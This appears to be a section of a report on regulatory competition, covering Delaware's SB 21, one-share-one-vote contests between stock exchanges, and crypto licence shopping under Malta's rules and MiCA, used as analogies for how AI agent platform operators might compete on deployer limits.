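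An earlier study by Bebchuk and Cohen found the opposite, that companies were more likely to stay in their home state if it had laws against takeovers. Eldar and Magnolfi repeated the analysis with controls for each state's other lasting characteristics, and the effect reversed. Kahan doubts that these laws have much effect in either direction, because companies can use a "poison pill", a defence that makes a hostile takeover very expensive, without any statute.

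For the period it covers, Eldar and Magnolfi's model is the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom. But its data end in 2013, and the companies that later pressured Delaware were not small, and many were not controlled by institutions.

### The Tesla ruling and Senate Bill 21

In January 2024 the Court of Chancery cancelled the 2018 pay package, initially worth about $56 billion, that Tesla had awarded to its chief executive, Elon Musk. The court held that Musk controlled Tesla and had failed to show that the award was entirely fair to the company (O'Connell, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package*). Musk then moved Tesla and his rocket company SpaceX out of Delaware.

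Delaware changed its law in March 2025, while Musk's appeal was pending. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) mainly concerns deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it. Suppose a founder who controls a listed company wants it to buy another of the founder's businesses. Under earlier court decisions, the founder needed approval from both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders to be safe from a lawsuit. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, either approval is now enough unless the deal would take the company private.

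SB 21 also limited shareholders' access to internal company documents. It narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder to someone with at least half of the shares, or a third of the shares and a managerial role, according to WHYY's *‘Shakedown’: Controversial legislation changing Delaware corporate law passes state Senate*. Delaware's Supreme Court reinstated Musk's pay in December 2025 and upheld SB 21 in February 2026. In the pay case, the court ruled only that cancellation was the wrong remedy and did not decide whether the package had been fair, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025).

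Researchers disagree about whether SB 21 harmed shareholders. Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, compared Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest listed US companies incorporated elsewhere. When the bill became public, the Delaware companies' shares fell about 1.4% relative to the others. The losses were concentrated in companies with large shareholders or with share classes that have different voting rights.

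By contrast, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025) reported that Delaware companies performed similarly to others between 17 February, when legislators introduced the bill, and 26 March. An average over all companies and more than five weeks could easily hide a brief drop among the companies the bill affected most. Khoo and Tallarita's result is more informative because the losses appeared where the law had removed protection, although their result comes from a single event.

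If they are right, share prices did fall to reflect the looser law, but a lower price protects only people who buy after they know what the rules will be. Those who already held shares bore the loss.

### Why Delaware changed its law

The people who wrote and defended SB 21 were open about their reasons. In January 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, had discussed a move with Texas officials. Governor Matt Meyer met Meta executives soon afterwards, according to Spotlight Delaware. The bill's Senate sponsor, Bryan Townsend, told WHYY that state leaders met in early February to discuss changing the law because Zuckerberg and other founders were talking about leaving.

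The House sponsor, Krista Griffith, opposed an amendment, arguing that it would encourage companies to leave. "Our goal is to have companies stay here, not leave here", she said, according to WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer signs corporate law overhaul legislation*. Potter Anderson, a law firm that represented the state when a shareholder challenged the law, also cites concern about companies relocating and the need to protect franchise revenue.

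Supporters gave another reason. Meyer said companies with and without a controlling shareholder had complained that Delaware's courts were becoming less predictable. But this is hard to separate from the threat to leave, since the companies said unpredictability might make them leave. On this evidence, Delaware loosened its law largely because companies threatened to leave.

Delaware acted more on threats to leave than on actual departures. James An, a lecturer at Stanford Law School, told legislators that more public companies had moved to Delaware than away from it in 2024. Supporters of the legislation conceded that they saw no sign of a mass exodus, but argued that by the time one appeared in the data, it would be too late to respond. A sandbox operator could reason the same way, so a few large deployers might win looser limits by talking about moving to a rival platform, even if they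 would not have moved.

An earlier episode suggests that companies may not follow through on such threats. In 2015 Delaware banned fee-shifting rules, under which a company could make shareholders who sued it pay its legal costs. Critics predicted that companies would leave. In *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Frankenreiter reports that they did not leave in large numbers, and that companies also stopped adopting these rules in states that still allowed them. He suggests that law firms may have changed their standard advice everywhere, and that large investors could oppose the rules more credibly once Delaware had banned them. Citing this episode, he urged legislators not to rush SB 21 through, though he acknowledged that Texas might offer controlling shareholders more freedom than Delaware did.

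### Companies that left and companies that never came

Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) tracks moves by large listed companies. Delaware gained a net four such companies in 2022 and 2023, then lost 11 between January 2024 and June 2025. By its count, most of the companies that left had a controlling shareholder as SB 21 defines one. The numbers are small for a state with more than two million registered entities, but some of the companies are very large.

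Companies kept leaving Delaware after SB 21. In June 2026, Dell's shareholders approved a move to Texas with 97% of the vote (Revell, 2026, *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*). That total does not show how outside shareholders voted, because insiders' shares usually count too. *Delaware’s federal court forced litigation funders into the open* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) reports that at least 30 companies had left in the two years to November. Sonnenfeld and Tian blame the Court of Chancery, which they accuse of defying the legislature. The trading firm Virtu announced its move to Texas in November, after a Delaware judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit against it.

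Even after SB 21, the Court of Chancery stopped Cloudflare in October 2026 from changing its share structure to preserve its founders' control. According to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*, the judge found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove that the committee reviewing the plan had acted to appease the founders. The court has scheduled a hearing in January 2027 on Meta's plan to create non-voting shares.

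Delaware has lost more ground among companies going public. A blog post, *DExit* (2026), cites figures from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey that put Delaware's share at over 80% in 2022–2024 but just under 62% in 2025, when Nevada had nearly 17% and Texas just under 4%. Nevada's share is well above what Eldar and Magnolfi's results would have suggested, although the figures count small and large companies equally.

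Of the 200 companies that went public in the first half of 2026, 109 were incorporated in the Cayman Islands and 57 in Delaware, according to *IPOs* (2026). But 112 of the 200 were shell companies that raise money to buy a private business later, so Delaware's 28.5% share reflects a boom in these shells and isn't comparable with the earlier figures. Saul Ewing's *Reassessing "DExit"* found that new Delaware registrations among businesses of all kinds, most of them private, grew in 2025.

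Other states have responded to Delaware. Texas created specialised business courts in 2023, and both Texas and Nevada revised their statutes in reaction to SB 21, according to the law firm Pomerantz. In the operators' game in the last section, by contrast, neither side loosened its limit in response to the other loosening its own.

The law professor Stephen Bainbridge concluded in *DExit Drivers* that the departures posed little serious threat to Delaware. Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman agree with much of his analysis but think Delaware's advantages have since weakened. In their reply, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026), they cite the fall in new listings, the new courts, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which left Delaware and urged others to follow.

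Their main addition concerns the franchise tax. A company pays it every year and may exist indefinitely, so its true cost is the present value of all future payments. For example, at a discount rate of 8% a year, a tax of $200,000 a year costs as much as a single payment of $2.5 million. A move that seems too expensive compared with one year's tax may therefore be worthwhile. A company can also reduce the tax by cutting the number of shares it is authorised to issue, but that makes it harder to raise money later. A company that operates in Texas pays Texas tax wherever it incorporates, so a Delaware charter is an additional expense.

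Some companies may leave Delaware simply because it is expensive, in which case a count of departures overstates how much companies want looser rules. A deployer might likewise change platforms for lower fees, and a researcher who saw only the move could wrongly think the deployer was escaping a conversion limit.

Texas may also prove less dependable than companies expected. In November 2026 its voters replaced three judges whom the Republican governor had appointed to the appeals court for business cases. They also elected a Democratic governor, who will choose the business court's judges in 2028. Fox expects this to strengthen Delaware. Texas has much less reason than Delaware to keep incorporated companies happy, because it earns so little from charters that its accounts don't list the revenue separately.

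### Shareholders, deployers and outsiders

Like a manager choosing a state, a deployer choosing a sandbox picks the rules and keeps the benefit, while other people bear some of the harm. In the earlier example, the founder of a listed company bore 40% of the loss from a lax law. The deployer that moved to an open venue bore none of the $60,000 of harm it caused.

Shareholders can protect themselves in ways that outsiders harmed by a sandbox cannot. They can vote against moving the company's charter to another state, and they can pay less for shares in a company with bad rules. A translator who loses work to agents has no vote on which platform those agents use, and can't respond by paying the deployer less because they buy nothing from it.

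Romano's defence of state competition depends on this difference. She argues that company law has no significant effects beyond managers and shareholders, so a state cannot profit by passing the costs to anyone else. She accepts that governments provide too much of a service when non-residents bear its costs. By her reasoning, competition among sandboxes could produce limits that are too loose even if competition among states has served shareholders well.

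Companies with a controlling founder most closely resemble a deployer. Their other shareholders can't always block a move, and those who already own shares can't go back and pay less for them. SB 21 mostly concerns these companies, and they made up most of the early departures. The pressure on Delaware therefore came mainly from companies where the people who bore the cost had the least say. One reason may be that the court decisions had restricted controlling founders in particular, so they had the most to gain from leaving.

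Deployers can also move more easily than companies. A company has one state of incorporation at a time and needs a shareholder vote to change it, while a deployer can use several platforms at once and switch without a vote. The network benefits that keep companies in Delaware would therefore be less effective at keeping deployers on a platform, as long as enough customers were already on the new one.

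Delaware also made its decision in public. Opponents of SB 21 testified against it, although they complained that the revised text had appeared less than three hours before a committee hearing. A platform operator, by contrast, can rewrite its terms of service without hearing from anyone. Congress can override all 50 states, but no government has the same power over operators in several countries.

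The ban on fee-shifting is the most encouraging precedent for a strict operator, since Delaware kept its companies and other states adopted the ban too. But if Frankenreiter's explanation is right, the ban spread partly because large investors wanted it and had the power to press for it. A conversion limit that mainly protected outsiders would have no similarly powerful group supporting it.

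## How stock exchanges competed on listing standards

Stock exchanges resemble sandbox operators more than US states do. An exchange is a private organisation that runs a market, charges companies and traders for using it, and can lose either to a rival. Its listing standards are the conditions a company must meet before its shares can trade there, such as having independent directors or a minimum number of shareholders. An exchange can delist a company that breaks these standards, which ends trading in its shares there, but the exchange then loses a customer.

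US exchanges have less freedom than sandbox operators because they must submit rule changes to the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Rights Offerings* (2026) describes a routine case in which the SEC let the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) list rights to buy new shares even when a company offers them to people who are not yet shareholders. The SEC approved the change in May 2026, about three months after the notice describing the proposal.

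### One share, one vote

The best-documented contest between exchanges concerned shareholders' votes. Founders can raise money without giving up control by selling shares with few or no votes to the public. *The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19C-4* (Bainbridge, 1991) traces the NYSE's objection to such shares back to the carmaker Dodge Brothers, which the exchange listed in 1925. Dodge sold the public $130 million of bonds, preferred shares and non-voting shares, while an investment bank controlled the company through voting shares that had cost it $2.25 million. After a public outcry, the NYSE announced in January 1926 that it would consider voting control before listing a company. By 1940 this had become a flat rule against non-voting common shares, though the NYSE made occasional exceptions, such as Ford in 1956.

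For decades few companies wanted unequal voting rights. More did in the 1980s because of hostile takeovers, since a bidder cannot outvote managers who control the votes. Bainbridge cites a survey of 44 public companies that adopted unequal voting rights between 1962 and 1984, of which 37 did so after January 1980. Another 34 companies adopted them between March 1986 and May 1987.

A common version shifted votes to managers gradually. Suppose managers own 200 of a company's 1,000 shares, and the company gives every shareholder one new ten-vote share for each share they hold. The managers still have 20% of the votes. But shareholders who want to sell a new share must first convert it into an ordinary one-vote share. Once all the outside shareholders have converted their new shares, the managers have 58% of the votes without spending anything.

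In 1984 General Motors announced a class of shares with half a vote each, in breach of the NYSE's "one share, one vote" rule. The exchange suspended enforcement rather than expel one of its most important companies. At the hearing recorded in the SEC's *New York Stock Exchange's Proposal Amending "One Share, One Vote" Rule* (1986), NYSE chairman John Phelan testified that by December 1986 more than 29 of the exchange's listed companies had shares with different voting rights. A sandbox operator whose largest deployer ignored a conversion limit would face a similar choice between enforcing the limit and keeping that deployer's revenue.

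### Why the NYSE gave way

Companies that disliked the rule had two other large markets. The American Stock Exchange (Amex) allowed one class of shares to carry up to ten times the votes of another if holders of the weaker shares could elect a quarter of the board. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran the Nasdaq market, had no voting rule. The three discussed a common standard with the SEC's chairman in June 1985 but could not agree.

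In September 1986 the NYSE asked to permit shares with unequal votes if a company won the support of a majority of its independent directors and a majority of the votes held by its public shareholders. The NYSE's *Proposed Rules Changes* (1986) gave competition as a reason. The exchange still believed "philosophically" in its old rule against unequal votes, but its board had concluded that it could not be expected to be the only exchange to keep it. The NYSE also cited a survey in which 86% of the 195 listed companies that replied favoured a change. Only six large institutional investors replied, so the survey mainly measured the preferences of listed companies, which were the exchange's paying customers.

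Amex's chairman, Arthur Levitt, urged the SEC to reject the NYSE's proposal to abandon its one share, one vote standard. He predicted that several hundred of the largest US companies would use the change to take votes away from shareholders. But he also said that Amex could not keep even its weaker rule if the NYSE dropped its own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reluctant Exchanges Back End to 1 Share, 1 Vote Rule*. Amex applied that same month to remove its restrictions entirely. The chairmen of both exchanges blamed the NASD, whose chairman replied that 95% of the shares traded over the counter already complied with one share, one vote.

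Phelan asked the SEC either to impose the rule on every large market or to let the NYSE relax it. He was reluctant to attribute the whole change to competition. Listed companies had told him that they needed flexibility to raise money, and that the exchange should not overrule shareholders who had approved unequal voting rights. The Office of Management and Budget (1988), part of the White House, said more directly that Amex and the NASD had begun to attract and keep companies because of their lenient voting rules, but it did not say how many.

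Even so, the budget office saw nothing wrong with this competition and called the exchanges' talks about a common rule "cartel-like". The Department of Justice (1986) had also supported the NYSE's proposal. It found no substantial evidence of a race to the bottom and argued that investors would pay less for shares with weaker voting rights. It thought companies should be free to choose their voting structure unless the choice substantially harmed minority shareholders or third parties. Looser conversion limits could fail that test, because some of the spillover harm falls on third parties.

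### Rule 19c-4 and the 1990 court decision

In July 1988 the SEC adopted Rule 19c-4 instead of ruling on the NYSE's proposal. The rule barred exchanges and Nasdaq from listing a company that reduced its existing shareholders' voting rights. A company could still go public with shares that carried unequal votes, because it had no public shareholders whose rights would be reduced.

Under the NYSE's proposal, shareholders could have agreed to give up their votes. The SEC thought requiring their approval offered too little protection. For example, a company might offer a higher dividend to shareholders who swapped their shares for ones with fewer votes. Each shareholder might accept, even if they would all have preferred that everyone refuse.

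One commissioner, Charles Cox, voted against the rule because he believed the SEC lacked the authority to make it. The Los Angeles Times' *1-Share, 1-Vote Securities Rule Adopted by SEC* also reported that lawyers and academics thought the NYSE was extremely unlikely to expel its most important companies.

The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down in June 1990. Williams (1990), in *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, held that Congress had given the SEC power over the information shareholders receive before a vote, but not over how companies divide votes among them. The SEC had argued that exchanges should not compete for listings by lowering their voting standards. Judge Williams thought this argument could extend federal control to all of company law. He did not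 decide whether the exchanges were in fact competing this way.

Standards did not collapse after the ruling. The NYSE had already adopted the text of Rule 19c-4 as its own standard, and the NASD did the same for Nasdaq's main tier in October 1990. But Amex returned to its old rule and considered letting companies introduce unequal voting rights with shareholder approval. In *Listing Standards on Shareholder Voting Rights*, SEC commissioner Roberts (1991) feared that the exchanges would again race to lower their standards. Roberts said the NYSE had indicated that it would keep its standard only if Amex upheld the same one. The NASD had also said it might change its rule depending on what the other markets did.

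Bainbridge was less worried, partly because the exchanges faced pressure from state regulators. Companies listed on the NYSE and Amex were exempt from state securities rules, and a California official threatened to seek an end to that exemption if the exchanges weakened their voting standards. The NASD wanted the same exemption for Nasdaq companies. Under an April 1990 agreement, a market's companies would be exempt only if the market adopted voting rules like Rule 19c-4. The exchanges had a commercial reason to stay strict, so the stability of their standards after the ruling is weak evidence that competition alone would have preserved them.

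### The common policy of 1994

Levitt later became chairman of the SEC. In February 1994 the commission asked all three markets to adopt a uniform rule, according to a client memo by Lipton (1994). The commission approved their common policy that December. The policy barred listed companies from disproportionately reducing the voting rights of existing public shareholders. Companies could not, for example, issue a new class of shares with extra votes after going public, or give more votes to people who had held their shares for longer.

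The SEC's *Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes* (1994) shows how much the policy still allowed:

- A company could go public with unequal votes.
- A company that already had a class of shares with extra votes could issue more of them, which Rule 19c-4 had generally prevented.
- A listed company could sell a new class of shares with fewer votes than its existing ones.
- Foreign companies could follow the law of their home country.
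- Listed companies that had already broken the new standard could generally keep their existing structures.

The markets also made it harder for companies to shop among them. If one market delisted a company for breaking the policy, the others would not list it. A company that had asked its home market whether a plan was allowed could not seek a better answer from another. Each of the three markets could still set a stricter standard and compete on fees and services.

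The 1994 policy was strictest where shareholders had the least protection. In the last section's example, the founder bore the full cost of lax rules before selling shares, but only part of it afterwards. The policy restricted the founder's choice only after the sale.

The NYSE has also interpreted the policy flexibly. Its guidance on voting rights describes a company that offered to swap one-vote shares for shares with a tenth of a vote. The NYSE allowed the offer, although it acknowledged that this seemed to conflict with the policy's wording. More importantly, going public with unequal voting rights became common, especially among technology companies. Google did so in 2004, and in 2017 Snap sold shares with no votes at all on the NYSE. The three markets had stopped one kind of competition, but their common standard was much looser than the rule the NYSE had defended for 60 years.

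It is unclear whether the looser standard hurt investors. Lel finds that share prices, adjusted for risk, rose on news that made it less likely that companies could adopt unequal voting rights, and fell on news that made it more likely. But investors seemed to favour unequal voting rights in well-governed companies and those that do a lot of research. In the long run, bans on unequal voting rights led to less research, lower profits and lower company values. Investors may therefore have gained from the looser standard despite their first reaction, but these results do not measure effects on anyone outside the companies.

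### Hong Kong, Singapore and London

The competition became international when Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, looked for a place to list in 2013. It wanted a group of partners, most of them managers, to nominate a majority of its directors. Hong Kong refused to allow this under its principle of one share, one vote. The NYSE allowed it, and Alibaba listed there in September 2014, raising $25 billion in what was then the largest initial public offering.

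Hong Kong's exchange named lost listings as a reason to change its rules. Its chief executive, Charles Li, wrote in 2013 that losing one or two companies mattered less than losing a generation of Chinese technology companies. The exchange proposed to allow shares with unequal voting rights but shelved the plan in 2015, after the city's securities regulator objected. The exchange tried again in 2017, and its consultation paper said that technology and similar companies that had listed in the previous ten years made up only 3% of Hong Kong's market value, compared with 47% on the NYSE and 60% on Nasdaq. The new rules took effect in April 2018, and Alibaba added a Hong Kong listing in November 2019.

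Singapore followed in June 2018. It was not simply copying Hong Kong, because a government committee had recommended the change in February 2017, before Hong Kong's second attempt. Singapore's exchange presented the rules as a way to attract fast-growing companies. It had not lost a listing as large as Alibaba's, although Manchester United had planned in 2011 to list there and chose New York the following year.

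In Britain a public regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets the listing rules. A government-commissioned review by Jonathan Hill in March 2021 reported that the number of listed companies had fallen by about 40% since 2008, and that London had attracted only 5% of the world's initial public offerings between 2015 and 2020. The FCA then allowed unequal votes in London's stricter "premium" tier. The chip designer Arm nevertheless chose Nasdaq in 2023. In July 2024 the FCA merged the tiers, relaxed the limits on unequal votes and stopped requiring shareholder votes on most large acquisitions. It acknowledged that the new rules allowed greater risk, but argued that economic growth required it.

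| Market and date | Who could hold extra votes | Most votes per share | When the extra votes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Nasdaq, 1994 | Holders of such shares in companies that went public with them | No cap | No fixed time |
| Hong Kong, 2018 | Directors of large, innovative companies | 10 | When the holder left the board or transferred the shares |
| Singapore, 2018 | Holders in newly listed companies the exchange found suitable | 10 | Generally on transfer or when the responsible director left |
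| London's premium tier, 2021 | Directors | 20 | After five years |
| London, 2024 | Individuals such as founders, and investors from before the listing | No cap | After ten years for institutional investors; no fixed time for individuals |

Hong Kong and Singapore loosened their rules but kept a cap that New York did not have. London's first reform was also cautious, but a second removed its main limits within three years. In January 2026 Britain eased another requirement by raising the amount of new shares that listed companies can generally issue without a prospectus, the detailed document that describes an offer to investors, from 20% to 75% of their existing share capital.

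Looser rules have not kept every company in London. The payments company Wise already had shares with unequal voting rights there, yet in July 2025 its shareholders approved moving its main listing to the US. Wise wanted access to more investors and easier trading in its shares. Companies that move to New York may have more freedom to set voting rights, but they also face a greater risk of shareholder lawsuits. Listing counts alone are therefore not enough to establish that companies prefer laxer rules, and regulators who assume this preference may give up protections without winning much business.

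### Foreign companies that list in the US

Some companies accept stricter rules to raise money. In *Why Are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?*, Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2004) compared 714 foreign companies that had US listings at the end of 1997 with 4,078 companies from the same countries without them. Tobin's Q, the ratio of market value to replacement cost used in the Delaware studies, was 16.5% higher for the companies with US listings. The gap was 37% for those on a major US exchange, where disclosure requirements were fullest. A difference remained after the researchers accounted for characteristics such as sales growth and industry.

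One explanation for why companies list on stricter exchanges, which researchers call bonding, is that strict rules limit how much a controlling shareholder can take from the company, making other investors more willing to fund it. Suppose a founder wants to raise $100 million for a project that will be worth $130 million. At home the founder could divert 30% of the value, leaving investors with at most $91 million, so they refuse. If US rules reduce the share the founder can divert to 10%, investors can receive up to $117 million and the project can go ahead. The founder can gain as much as $30 million from it, but gives up some chances to take money from the existing business. A founder with no project to fund would have less reason to accept the stricter rules.

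Doidge and colleagues found that investors placed a higher value on expected sales growth in companies with US listings, especially those from countries with weak investor protection. This fits the theory, but a comparison at one date can't fully separate the effect of listing from existing differences between companies that list and those that don't. Gozzi, Levine and Schmukler (2008) followed more than 9,000 companies in 74 countries over time in *Internationalization and the Evolution of Corporate Valuation*. Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to its assets, rose in the year before companies went to foreign markets and in the year they did so. It fell sharply the year after because their assets had grown, although their market value stayed high. Companies may therefore have gone abroad when they had good opportunities, rather than becoming permanently more valuable because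 of stricter rules.

Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2009) responded to some of these doubts in *Has New York Become Less Competitive than London in Global Markets?* They found a premium for US exchange listings in every year from 1990 to 2005, even after allowing for lasting, unobserved differences between companies. Listings on London's Main Market had no premium in any year. This is better evidence that a US listing itself is valuable, although it doesn't identify which feature of the US market investors value.

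Siegel (2005), in *Can Foreign Firms Bond Themselves Effectively by Renting U.S. Securities Laws?*, concluded that reputation explained the benefits of a US listing better than the threat of legal action. Siegel found that the SEC and minority shareholders had rarely enforced US law effectively against foreign companies. Some insiders at Mexican companies took money from their businesses and went unpunished. Companies that came through an economic downturn with a clean reputation later found it easier to raise outside money.

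A 2010 US Supreme Court decision provided another test by limiting shareholders' ability to sue foreign companies in American courts. If legal liability reassured investors, the companies' share prices should have fallen. *What Makes the Bonding Stick?* (Licht, Poliquin and colleagues, 2018) found that they rose or showed no significant change. This gives little support to the idea that investors value US listings because they can sue. The listings may still reassure investors by exposing companies to analysts, journalists and demanding shareholders.

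### When strict rules attract customers

General Motors already had public shareholders and wanted the exchange to give it more freedom in setting their voting rights. A foreign company raising money in New York still had to persuade investors to buy its shares, and a listing on the same exchange could help because its standards were demanding. Strict rules are most likely to attract customers who need outsiders' trust, provided those outsiders can see which venue the customer has chosen.

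The second condition may be harder for sandboxes to meet than for stock exchanges, because investors can easily find out where a company has listed its shares. Even a new translation firm with no reputation would gain little from a strict sandbox if its clients used software that picked agents automatically without showing where they were registered.

A foreign company listed on a US exchange must disclose information about its whole business, including operations and shareholders elsewhere, but a sandbox's rules cover only what a deployer does on that platform. A deployer can run one copy of its agent on a strict platform to win clients' trust and another on an open platform to cash out its earnings. The strict platform's conversion limit applies only to what the first copy earns, so clients would be wrong to treat registration there as a commitment by the whole firm.

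## Where crypto trading went when rules tightened

Many crypto traders hold accounts at several exchanges (websites where people buy, sell and store digital tokens), much as a deployer might run agents on two platforms. They can move tokens between exchanges cheaply at any hour, so if tighter rules drive business away in any market, they should do so in this one.

Exchanges, token issuers and traders have all moved in response to rules, but their moves tell us about different choices.

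| Who moves | What they change | Nearest counterpart among agent platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | The country whose rules they follow | An operator that sets up abroad |
| Token issuers | The region where they register a new project | A founder choosing where to start an agent business |
| Traders | The exchange they trade on | A deployer that moves its agent to another platform |

News coverage concentrates on exchanges that change country. Traders who change exchange are a better guide to whether deployers would leave a strict platform.

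### Binance and Malta

In early 2018 Binance, then the largest crypto exchange by value traded, was based in Hong Kong. It had recently pulled staff out of Japan, where the regulator objected that it had no licence. That March it announced plans for an office in Malta, as Meyer (2018) reported in *Cryptocurrency Exchange Binance Moves to Malta*. Its founder, Zhao Changpeng, called the country "very progressive", and Malta's prime minister welcomed the company on Twitter. The government was preparing an authority to certify blockchain companies and a legal framework for selling new tokens, and Binance was advising it on these plans.

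Malta passed its Virtual Financial Assets Act later that year. The act gave crypto businesses a recognised legal status, and it let existing firms operate without a licence during a transitional period that ended on 31 October 2019. By then 34 firms had told the regulator that they intended to apply, 21 of them about exchanges, according to MFSA's *34 prospective Virtual Financial Asset (VFA) Service Providers submit letter of intent* (2019). (MFSA is the Malta Financial Services Authority.)

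Lovin Malta, a news site, reported in January 2020 that only eight firms had formally applied for a licence in Malta and none had one. Some months later, MaltaToday's *Malta's cryptocurrency flop* put the number of applicants at 26. Another 57 firms that had used the transitional period never started an application, and Malta had still not licensed anyone.

Malta had advertised itself as welcoming to crypto firms, then passed a law that most of the firms that came would not or could not satisfy. MFSA (2023) later said that it had "very high expectations" of new entrants, which may explain why firms gave up. Or many of them may have wanted only the months of operating without a licence. In either case, the number of firms that arrived in 2018 is weak evidence of how loose Malta's rules were.

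Critics accused countries like Malta of starting a race to the bottom in financial transparency. *Islands unchained* (Biedermann and Moncada, 2024) defends Malta's 2018 act as an early model for the EU's later crypto law. It attributes the country's year on an international money-laundering watch list, starting in 2021, to a political corruption case rather than to the act. But the paper compares the wording of laws, which can't show how firmly Malta applied its own.

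Binance never got a licence under the act. After a news report called it a "Malta-based" company, MFSA's *Public Statement* (2020) said that Binance was not authorised there and that the regulator did not oversee it. The Block's *Binance is 'not authorised' to operate in Malta* reported Binance's reply that it had several regulated entities around the world, some run by partners. Malta Business Weekly's *MFSA warning to the public regarding Binance* reported that the regulator later repeated its warning, after other countries had issued their own and complaints had increased.

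For years afterwards, Binance declined to name a headquarters. A company that serves customers over the internet can try to avoid choosing a jurisdiction, although accounts of regulatory competition usually assume that a business has to choose one.

American law applied to Binance wherever its offices were, because it had served American customers. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking laws on money laundering, unlicensed money transmission and sanctions, and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and resigned. A government could apply its laws to an agent platform in the same way if enough of the platform's deployers or buyers lived in its territory.

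Binance has since accepted a home regulator. In December 2025 the financial regulator of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a free zone with its own commercial law, licensed three Binance companies to run the exchange's worldwide platform. Binance's position was weaker in Europe.

### Choosing a licence under MiCA

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) replaced separate national rules for crypto businesses with a single rulebook. Its requirements for exchanges took effect on 30 December 2024. National authorities issue the licences, and an exchange licensed in one country can serve customers throughout the bloc, which lawyers call passporting.

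Countries that share a rulebook may not check applicants equally carefully, so an exchange may apply wherever it expects the quickest approval. The country that issues the licence gains jobs and fees, while most of the customers who would lose money if the exchange failed live elsewhere. A small country has an especially strong incentive to be lenient, because its residents are a tiny share of those customers.

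Borri and Shakhnov (2026), in *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?*, list the licences of 14 large exchanges. They class seven as licensed under MiCA, with two each in Luxembourg, Malta and Austria, one in Ireland, and none in Germany or France. OKX, which runs the agent marketplace described earlier, got its Maltese licence on 27 January 2025, four weeks after the rules took effect. Licence shopping would produce this pattern, but exchanges might also choose a country for its taxes or because they already had staff there.

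Malta's speed worried other regulators. According to CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*, a senior official asked in June 2025 how such a small country could approve so many licences so quickly and still make proper checks. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published a review of Malta's licensing the following month.

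BusinessNow.mt reported that Malta fully met expectations for its supervisory set-up and resources, largely met them for supervising firms after licensing, and only partially met them for the licensing process. It received the last grade because several "material issues" were still unresolved when it authorised the firm. The reviewers could not see why Malta had not used the application to make the firm fix its main deficiencies first, according to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*.

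MFSA (2025) welcomed the review and emphasised its overall result, that Malta was "largely meeting expectations". The reviewers also found that Malta's regulator had enough staff and expertise, so it probably licensed a firm with unresolved problems because it put speed ahead of thoroughness. The review does not establish that the regulator did this to attract business.

In September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly. Malta opposed centralisation. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed giving ESMA direct supervision of crypto service providers, so firms would gain much less by choosing one member state over another. The European Parliament and the member governments must agree to the change. National authorities were still in charge in June 2026, when the MFSA's *VFA Licence and Transition to CASP under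 the Markets in Crypto-Assets Act* (2026) set out how firms were to move from Maltese licences to MiCA ones.

That letter referred to a statement two days earlier in which ESMA told unauthorised firms to wind down in an orderly way, because MiCA's transitional period was about to end. On 24 June 2026 Binance had a week left to obtain a licence or start closing its EU business, and it promised to stay in Europe despite a setback in Greece, according to the Greek news site Skai.gr's *Η Binance δεσμεύεται να παραμείνει στην Ευρώπη παρά το ελληνικό «μπλόκο»* (2026).

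In 2018, Binance could respond to a warning from Japan by opening an office in Malta. By 2026, it needed a licence to keep serving Europeans, though it could still choose which EU country to apply to. MiCA, the EU's crypto regulation, had therefore stopped exchanges from shopping for a venue where they could serve Europeans without a licence, but it encouraged them to look for the national regulator that was least demanding in applying the same rules.

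### Token sales after the SEC's 2017 report

In an initial coin offering, a project raises money by selling newly created tokens. In July 2017 the SEC concluded that the tokens sold by the DAO, an investment fund run by software, were securities. The same reasoning could apply to many other offerings, so selling tokens from the US became legally riskier.

*Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) examined whether offerings then shifted to Europe by counting those launched each month in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021. Its statistical model estimates that Europe had 13.88 more offerings per month after the SEC's report, relative to the other regions. The paper's published totals yield the same figure.

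| Offerings per month | Europe | Average of the other seven regions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 to June 2017 | 2.60 | 0.49 |
| July 2017 to December 2021 | 18.67 | 2.68 |
| Increase | 16.07 | 2.19 |

Subtracting 2.19 from 16.07 leaves 13.88, but this assumes that a worldwide boom adds the same *number* of offerings to every region. Offerings were growing explosively in this period, and Europe started with about five times as many as the average region elsewhere. Even if Europe had only grown at the same rate as the others, the subtraction would have left about nine extra offerings a month.

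Offerings grew faster in Europe, by a factor of 7.2 compared with 5.4 elsewhere, and Europe's share of the world's offerings rose from 43% to 50%. Sharma and colleagues also ran versions of their test based on proportional growth and confirmed a significant increase. The shift towards Europe was real, but a gain of seven percentage points describes its size better than 14 offerings a month does.

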